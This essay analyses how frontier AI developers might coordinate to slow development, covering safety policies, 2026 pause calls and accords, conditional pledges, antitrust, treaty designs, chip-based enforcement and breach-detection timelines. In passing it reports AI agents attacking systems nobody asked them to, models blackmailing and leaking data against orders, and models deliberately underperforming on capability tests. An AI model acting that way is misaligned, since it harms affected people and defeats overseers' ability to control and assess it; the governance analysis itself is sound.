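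Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, retains the appendix. Time magazine reported in February that Anthropic was promising to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

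A leader can delay more easily than a company that is behind, so the new promise is more believable than the old one. But it obliges Anthropic to do very little in a close race, when rivals are most likely to push each other into taking risks. At the end of 2026, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was level with OpenAI and that the condition did not apply.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted its safeguards might depend on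 whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses are reasonable for each company on its own, since its safeguards protect the public less if a rival sells an equally dangerous system without any. Together, the clauses let the least careful developer loosen everyone's standards. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than that developer, but it could still lower its standards a long way if the other developer's are very low.

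### What the Seoul signatories did

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

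Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, and it missed its own May deadline for finishing it. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

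Compliance was therefore partial even with the promise that was easiest to check, to publish a document by a certain date. Outsiders can hardly check the promise to abandon a dangerous model, since each company chooses its own limit and knows most about its own models. Anthropic's revision in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with that promise. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would no longer pause or delay models even if development overtook its safety measures, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The Seoul commitments gave governments and rivals no way to punish the company.

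### The calls of June and July 2026

On 4 June, less than four months after it gave up its own promise to pause, Anthropic called for a way to let all leading developers slow down together. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, made the argument and warned that AI might soon reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of it.

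Anthropic argued that pausing alone would change who led the field but would not give society time to deliberate. For that, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause too in that case, which is weaker than promising to do so. It also recognised that a developer that cheated could take the lead, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

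The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that similar warnings three years earlier had not come true, and that American unemployment was still only 4.3 per cent. This is a fair criticism of people who predicted disaster by 2026, but not of the concern that AI research could speed itself up, which could happen while most people still had jobs. Anthropic's figures are not conclusive either, because writing eight times as much code does not necessarily make AI improve eight times as fast.

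In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

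The signatories were asking for the means to make an agreement possible later. They did not promise to slow down, or to stop working if their employers refused. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge can help in an assurance game, where a developer that privately wants to hold back may race only because it thinks its rivals don't want to. But Ilya Sutskever, head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a badly implemented version could make things worse.

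### From the September essay to the Paris Call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about that summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

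Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which does not itself slow anyone down.

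Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk also said development needed to slow down. These endorsements came within days, but none of the three executives named a speed or a date for a joint slowdown.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies to establish: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Only the auditor or evaluator is outside the company. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.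 The accord sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's statement as treating the matter as settled. OpenAI presented many new products on the same day.

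President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered another group on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers committed to disclosing known risks and supporting independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training. But they did not agree on when they would have to use them, so a company could keep this promise without ever slowing down.

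The Dutch text lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign. Of the six companies that had signed Trump's accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed Macron's.

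Getting more developers to sign might have required weakening terms that were already weak. But the missing signatures are a serious problem for any limit on speed. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone had agreed to slow down, Google could have overtaken them without breaking a promise.

### A wait of 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law to fill some of these gaps. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a leading model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every leading company. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company planned to use it only internally.

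The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the period substantially. This would slow self-improvement because each model helps to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports two further provisions, which would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for negligent harm even if they complied with the federal law.

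For now, Anthropic will observe a waiting period of only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

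The delay does much less for safety, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI was automating its own research, he expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days over the same period would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts.

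So a developer acting alone may give up much of its lead to give the world a few more days. This is the best argument for coordination, but it is also a reason to choose measures that slow progress more for the same loss of lead. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, and would pause that research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. Over six generations of models, it would add only 84 days.

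In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a different rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratory with the best model would not use it to work on more advanced AI, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then by definition not advance. However, the second-best laboratory could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. The rule would spread power more evenly, which Howard also wanted, but it would give each laboratory a reason to keep its best model secret to avoid officially leading.

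In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies partly on agreements and partly on a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could plausibly spread practices such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to spread restraint, because a company that slows down usually has a worse product to offer customers. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

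### Did anyone slow down?

The September statements did not visibly slow the industry in October and November. In November, Mowshowitz was reviewing new models from both leading companies, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 20 November, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, down from its March 2025 estimate of about seven months. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

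These figures are an imperfect test. Before September, companies had probably already trained much of what they released that autumn, and METR's trend covers a longer period than two months. If a company delays training in November, the effect will appear in its 2027 models.

Companies' internal actions are better evidence of change. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It later held back one leading model from full internal use and paused the general release of new ones. It also delayed training, which freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. OpenAI delayed training too, and Altman postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

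The statements probably made such steps easier by showing each company that its main rivals were also worried. But each company chose its own measures, and either could end its delay without breaking an agreement with the other.

### "We will if they will"

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back if others do. It should remove the fear of being the only one to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, holding back together is worth 3 to each player and racing together is worth 2. A player that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose that A and B can each pledge to hold back if the other makes the same pledge, and otherwise to race. If they keep their pledges and a player that has not pledged always races, the results are:

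| | B pledges | B does not pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A pledges** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A does not pledge** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If B pledges, A gets 3 by pledging and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 either way. Pledging therefore never leaves A worse off than refusing, whereas an unconditional promise to hold back would leave it with 0 if B raced.

Even so, both may fail to pledge, because neither gains by pledging alone. If they do pledge, but each promises to stop once the other *has stopped*, both can keep their promises while racing for ever. They need to promise to stop at the same moment, for example thirty days after the last of them signs. Many treaties similarly take effect only once a certain number of states have joined. Anthropic's June offer did not specify which developers would have to stop or on what date.

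The more developers a pledge depends on, the less likely it is to take effect. If each developer is 80 per cent likely to agree and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 51 per cent with three developers and about 26 per cent with six. A pledge that required fewer of them to agree would be more likely to take effect, but it would leave more rivals free to overtake those that stopped.

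A pledge also fails if nobody can check the condition. Suppose B says it is holding back but races in secret, and A has a probability *q* of finding out immediately and racing too. B's expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 4 − 2*q*, compared with 3 if it is honest. B therefore cheats if *q* is below one half, and A expects this, so it has no reason to stop. If A finds out only after a delay, B can gain from cheating even at a higher *q*.

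In the assurance game, by contrast, B has no reason to cheat if it expects A to hold back. Developers in that position might be able to cooperate with little more than public statements and some trust. But a developer cannot easily tell whether its rival sees the race the same way, because a rival that planned to cheat would make the same statements.

### Are companies free to slow down already?

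Sacks answered the calls for coordination by saying that companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no American law requires a company to train a bigger model, and Anthropic and OpenAI showed in the autumn that they could delay. A company that demands a law before taking easy precautions may also be looking for an excuse. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and only competition seems to prevent Anthropic from doing so.

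But a company that can slow itself down still cannot slow down its rivals. Amodei's decision to wait 14 days instead of 60 may show that Anthropic fears being overtaken, or that it takes the danger less seriously than he says. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. A rule that bound all the leading companies would remove the first explanation.

Companies that tried to write such a rule themselves might break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges have long treated agreements between competitors to limit output as among the worst offences, and a pact to delay new models could look like one. Companies can be fined, managers can go to prison, and harmed customers can sue for three times their losses. The companies could argue that the pact protected the public, but the Supreme Court has been unwilling to accept safety as a justification for suppressing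 competition.

According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety standards but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He is right about steps a company can take on its own, such as delaying a model, admitting evaluators or copying a rival's safeguards. Companies can usually also share safety research and develop technical standards together if they avoid exchanging commercial secrets.

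Altman's view is less convincing for a joint limit on speed, and even a public conditional pledge carries some legal risk. In 2004 the American advertising company Valassis told investors that it would stop fighting for its only rival's customers if the rival left its own customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis of inviting the rival to collude, although the rival had not agreed, and Valassis settled in 2006. Developers would have a better defence, because they would be trying to prevent a catastrophe rather than to raise prices. But a company's lawyers might still advise it not to make such a pledge.

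The government can reduce this antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, though customers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restrains them all, because courts protect joint lobbying as a form of petitioning the government. A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that wait 60 days on the government's orders have not agreed with one another to do so.

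## Ways to bind a winner in advance

A developer that has only signed a contract or published a pledge can still break it after winning. During the race, developers could also arrange matters so that a later breach would be impossible or would leave the winner worse off. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explains how people make such commitments, using the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The offer is then final, because even a slightly higher price, plus the forfeit, would cost him more than the house is worth to him.

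Promises can work in the same way. Some are backed by a kind of collateral. Schelling points out that nobody could safely lend to companies if they lacked the legal "right" to be sued, and rulers once exchanged hostages. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to give up the option altogether by making the island useless for that purpose.

Collateral works best when the prize is predictable. In the earlier example, the winner of a prize of 100 owes its rivals 40 and expects to lose only 16 if it refuses to pay. Suppose it had deposited slightly more than 24 during the race with a custodian, who would give the money to the rivals if the winner broke its promise. The winner would then do better to pay. But if the prize grew to 10,000 and the debt to 4,000, the deposit would have to be nearly 4,000, or about 40 times the whole prize anyone had expected.

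Schelling also noted that the seller could undo such a commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A winner could likewise bribe or threaten the custodian, or pressure the losers, since whoever receives a promise can release the other side from it. Britain released the United States from such a promise in 1948, when it gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb. A device therefore binds a winner only if the winner can neither undo it nor get others to undo it.

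### A joint project

If developers built AGI together, none of them would win alone. The usual models for an international project are the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. They think Intelsat is a better model in one respect, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

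The United States could have built the satellite system by itself. Instead, it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members were deadlocked after 60 days.

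These terms were temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones later, expecting to lose influence. It kept its promise. From 1973 the new terms capped its share of the vote at 40 per cent and required the American company that managed the system to hand that job to Intelsat. So a technological leader has given up control as agreed, which is more encouraging than what happened with the bomb. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway, and it needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and accept ground stations. An AGI could increase its owner's lead and remove the owner's need for partners. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence.

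Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders together 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept to the rules, and 23 per cent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

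These voting rules would not bind the United States. Under the draft, enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The other members could never reach that threshold on their own, so the United States could veto any action against itself. Companies could buy shares but not votes, and if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or just over two thirds. Only the separate requirement for six founders to agree would then prevent it from passing major decisions alone.

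The draft therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

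A determined American government could get around some of these safeguards. It could disconnect the switches in data centres on its own territory. The host might also be able to copy a model when it is decrypted to run. But if the United States seized the project, it would lose the half of the computing power that is abroad, and that might deter it if the remaining half was not enough to keep its lead. Putting most of the data centres abroad would be a stronger safeguard, though it would give the United States less reason to join.

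Another weakness of the draft is that it postpones the permanent terms until 2045 or up to five years after AGI, whichever is sooner. If AGI arrives first, the members could be negotiating when the United States needs the others least. They should settle the division of power and profits before then. Even this might not be enough. The 2025 report leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

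A joint project could also create the danger it is meant to prevent, because it would have a monopoly on AGI and whoever captured it would have no competitor. Forethought's main doubts about the project include concentration of power, bureaucracy and poor decisions. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in return for a lead large enough to let the project slow down later. China would be welcome to join but would not be a founder, and if it declined, the project would be one side of a race between blocs. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that wide shareholding in AI companies would be more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN, although shareholders would still depend on the winner to respect their rights.

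### Keeping rivals level

Developers could instead remain separate and agree that nobody may pull far ahead, which would prevent a winner from emerging rather than bind one. The leader would share its research, wait for the others or accept a limit on its computing power. Each developer could then still retaliate against a breach, for example by withdrawing shared knowledge.

Developers will find it harder to stay level as progress speeds up, because a lead of a few months becomes a much wider gap in capability. A delay in sharing that hardly matters at first could later give the leader a very large advantage.

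What the parties equalise also matters. If two states limit the computing power they use to train each model, they can still find better algorithms, and the state with more chips can use more AIs to look for them. A cap on total computing power for AI would address this, and inspectors could check it by tracking chips. But the United States would have to give up most of its large lead in computing power or wait for China to catch up. A direct limit on what models can do would in theory be better still, but a developer could get around it by training its models to perform badly on the tests.

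The leader can stop complying with any of these arrangements. If it does so openly, its rivals are still close enough to respond. The danger is that it will secretly build a lead and leave only when the others can no longer catch up. The parties to an agreement to stay level therefore have to detect breaches while they are still small.

Sharing research or models also spreads dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each extra developer with a copy might mishandle it or let it be stolen. Making developers equally capable would also remove the lead that might let a responsible one slow down. Developers can avoid some of these problems by granting access to models without handing over the weights, or by having the leader wait for the others to catch up instead of teaching them. Even then, they may keep racing unless they agree on restraint as well as equality.

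### Exchange in small steps

Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to keep their own money once the other has paid, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the sum into small payments, each risks only one payment at a time and has a reason to keep paying so that the other does too.

Suppose that two developers each offer a concession, such as access to research, that costs them 40 and is worth 60 to the other. Each gains 20 if both keep their word. They could make a single exchange, or ten exchanges in which each gives something that costs 4 and is worth 6 to the other:

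| | One exchange | First of ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by cheating | 40 | 4 |
| Future gains lost if the other then stops | 0 | 18 |
| Net gain from cheating | 40 | −14 |

Splitting the concession removes the temptation to cheat at the start, but not at the end. At the ninth exchange, a developer that cheats saves 4 and loses only the gain of 2 from the tenth, and at the tenth it loses nothing. If both developers foresee this, each may stop cooperating earlier to avoid being cheated, and the whole arrangement can collapse. Leaving the number of exchanges open is safer. If each exchange is at least two thirds likely to lead to another, the expected future gains are at least 4, so a developer gains nothing by cheating.

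A race has an uncertain end of this kind, since nobody knows when someone will win. But a winner gains little from its rivals' concessions. If their value to the winner fell from 6 to 3, it would be giving up 4 to get 3, and it would stop cooperating.

Splitting a debt into instalments helps even less when only the winner owes anything. Suppose the winner owes 40 in ten equal instalments, and its rivals can impose only one penalty, with an expected value of 16, however many instalments it misses. It would refuse to pay anything, just as it would if the 40 were due at once. But if it had paid six instalments before it won, it would owe only 16, and the penalty would be just enough to make it pay the rest.

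So developers have to transfer at least 24 of the 40 before the race ends, while nobody knows who will win. Exchanging shares in one another would not cancel out as equal cash payments would, because shares become valuable only if the company that issued them succeeds. Developers can also grant access to a model one month at a time and withhold the next month after a breach. Handing over the model's weights in parts would not be useful, since a tenth of the weights is of little use and nobody can take back the full set.

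### Chips that need several states' consent

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an agreement into the chips that run AI. Manufacturers would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would control all data going in or out. This processor could just monitor the chip, or it could also block computations that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

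States would give their consent through software updates. Each chip would stop working unless its owner regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. The chip would accept new rules only if several states had signed them cryptographically, so no state could change the rules by itself.

The states would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. If all of them had to sign every update, any one could disable everyone's chips by withholding its signature. If a single state could extend the old rules, it could publicly agree to stricter ones while secretly keeping some of its own chips under the old ones. Requiring a majority for an extension would reduce both problems, although with three states, two could still coerce the third.

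The same chips could help a winner share its AI. The winner could install a model on chips in another country. That country could then use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the winner could not take it back. This comes close to an unbreakable promise, but only for models already delivered. The winner could keep the next model to itself unless its own chips prevented it from running models it had not yet shared. That restriction would be hard to build without a trusted intermediary to confirm delivery.

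Petrie and colleagues think that agreements between two major states could be stable whether the chips enforced rules or only monitored compliance. In their model, the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning a race is worth *U*. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability *d* if the race resumes. A state that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability *w*, provided that there is no catastrophe. It therefore gains by breaking the agreement if

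*U*(1 − *d*)*w* > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the state benefits from a breach only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. If it is worth 3, the threshold falls to 37 per cent, so a state would break the agreement even if its rival noticed at once and had an equal chance of winning the race that followed. A state that expected a decisive strategic advantage might well value winning that highly.

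Treating losing as no better than a catastrophe is also unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5, the threshold in the original example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent, because a failed breach would be less disastrous. This need not count against sharing the prize, because a breach would never be worthwhile if the winner had to provide the loser's 0.5 out of its own 1.5.

The case for building rules into chips, rather than relying on monitoring, is that even a powerful state could not suddenly abandon them. This is a major advantage after the race, when the losers might learn from monitoring that the winner had broken its word but no longer be able to do anything about it. A chip could still block a forbidden computation.

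Before the race ends, however, enforced rules may be less stable than a monitored agreement. If a state breaks a monitored agreement, its rival can immediately put its own chips to the same use. The first state might then have a 60 per cent chance of winning, which would make the breach worth 0.81, too little to justify attempting it. Under enforced rules, a state might secretly find a flaw that unlocked its own chips while its rival's remained restricted. If that gave it a 90 per cent chance of winning, the breach would be worth 1.22. Enforced rules therefore make breaches rarer but more rewarding.

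Monitored agreements could collapse more suddenly, since every state would still have unrestricted chips ready for a race. But the fear of such a collapse could discourage breaches. If a collapse raised the risk of catastrophe to 30 per cent, a state would need a 95 per cent chance of winning for a breach to be worthwhile. Monitoring looks more stable while states are closely matched and can detect breaches quickly, and rules are more useful once one state is far ahead.

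A winner could still escape the rules by making ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that states able to produce chips could gradually leave the agreement this way. No country had a complete supply chain for the best chips in 2025, so this might take years, but an AGI could shorten the process. It could also look for flaws that the designers of the enclosures had missed. Petrie and colleagues expected secure versions to take several years to develop, and a race might end before then. A government could impose the same chips on companies more easily, because it could inspect their data centres and punish tampering.

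### AI that keeps its owner's promises

AGI could replace the people who might refuse to help a winner break its word. *Law-Following AI 3* warns that AI systems that did whatever their owner wanted would make it harder to believe promises about what anyone would do after AGI. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, add that AI agents would not fear prosecution or damage to their careers. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

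Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states use AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If such agents did most of a winner's work, the winner might have nobody to carry out a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make promises to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable, and that states would need fewer intrusive inspections.

A winner that had the weights of a treaty-following AI could retrain it to remove the restriction, or use a different model without one. Its rivals would need some control over its chips or weights to prevent this, so treaty-following AI would have to be combined with another mechanism. The AI agents would also have to interpret the treaty, including whether the winner had reached AGI and now had to share it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the agents could apply the general international rules for interpreting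 treaties, or that a treaty could set up its own tribunal.

Making an AI reliably obey any set of constraints is also difficult. In tests, leading models have used blackmail and leaked sensitive information despite direct orders not to. And governments might not accept AI that could refuse their orders. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, and a military AI that put a treaty with China above the president's orders would be far harder to accept.

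A state would be more willing to bind its AI if its rival did the same. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions one way to make such commitments verifiable, the program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, both could submit this one:

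*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

If both do so, both hold back and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 2. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium even though they play only once. Submitting programs that always race is also an equilibrium, so the players still have to agree on which kind to submit.

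The players could extend such a program to cover what happens after the race, so that the winner's program paid 40 if the loser's program would have done the same. This works only if neither player can replace its program after the other has read it, and if the programs control the money. Modern AI systems are much harder to read than a line of code, and a developer that let rivals inspect its system fully might enable them to copy it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

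### The same power makes threats credible

Anything that helps a developer make a believable promise may also help it make a believable threat. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Suppose two states have to divide a prize of 100, and a conflict would leave each with 10. If A deploys an AI that will irrevocably start the conflict unless A gets 80, B does better to accept 20. Each state therefore has a reason to commit first. If both do so before learning of the other's demand, the conflict starts and each gets 10. Schelling described the same danger using letters that bind the sender when signed but reach the other side too late.

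Automatic threats can also go wrong by accident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders could no longer order it. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

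Letting people intervene would make such accidents less likely, but it would also make commitments less credible, because a winner could use the same override to break a promise. Limiting automatic commitments to actions that are safe to take by mistake would help. A winner can recover a payment made too early or restart a data centre that shut down unnecessarily, but it cannot undo a missile strike. Even this limit is hard to enforce, because an AI that can irrevocably promise to share computing power can also irrevocably threaten to cut it off.

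## Detecting a breach in time

Most ways of restraining developers depend on catching a cheat early. The others must notice the breach, agree that it happened and respond before the defector has a lead they can no longer reverse. Breakout time is how long the defector needs, from the start of its breach, to gain that lead. A verification system is good enough if

detection time + response time < breakout time

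Detection time lasts until the other parties are sure enough to act, so it includes any dispute over ambiguous evidence. Response time lasts until the response takes effect. This might be days if a government orders a company to shut down a data centre. A ban on selling chips to a state works much more slowly, because the state can keep using the chips it has.

Nuclear inspectors also have to detect a breach in time. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often inspectors have to check. They add that a state that cares little about the distant future may still keep its word if it expects its rivals to catch and punish a breach quickly.

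### How long a secret training run takes

Suppose a defector could break out by completing one training run of 10²⁷ operations, and it has hidden 10,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, achieves in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. With 100,000 hidden chips, it takes about 290 days.

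Better algorithms shorten this, because the defector can train an equally capable model with fewer operations:

| Operations needed | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| Half as many | 4.0 years | 145 days |
| A quarter as many | 2.0 years | 72 days |
| A tenth as many | 289 days | 29 days |

A defector can also wait for algorithms to improve before it starts training. If the number of operations needed halves every year, a defector with 10,000 chips finishes soonest by waiting about two and a half years and then training for about 17 months. Including the wait, this takes just under four years instead of eight. If the number halves every six months, the total can fall to about two and a half years.

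Suppose that the other parties search for hidden chips once a month, with a 30 per cent chance of success each time, and need 90 days to respond. If the defector has 100,000 chips and needs 289 days, six searches take place early enough for them to respond in time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. In the earlier example of conditional pledges, cheating was worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below one half, so 88 per cent would deter it. Once better algorithms have halved the work, only one search comes early enough and the chance falls to 30 per cent. When they have halved it again, the defector needs only 72 days, and the others would respond too late even if they discovered the breach on the first day. An agreement could therefore become unenforceable within a couple of years, even if inspections were just as effective and the defector hid no more chips.

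Real breakout times could be shorter than these if a defector starts from a powerful model it already has or has stolen, since improving that model might take far fewer operations. They could also be longer, because after finishing a training run the defector still needs chips to run many copies of the model, and time to turn their work into an advantage, before it can become dominant.

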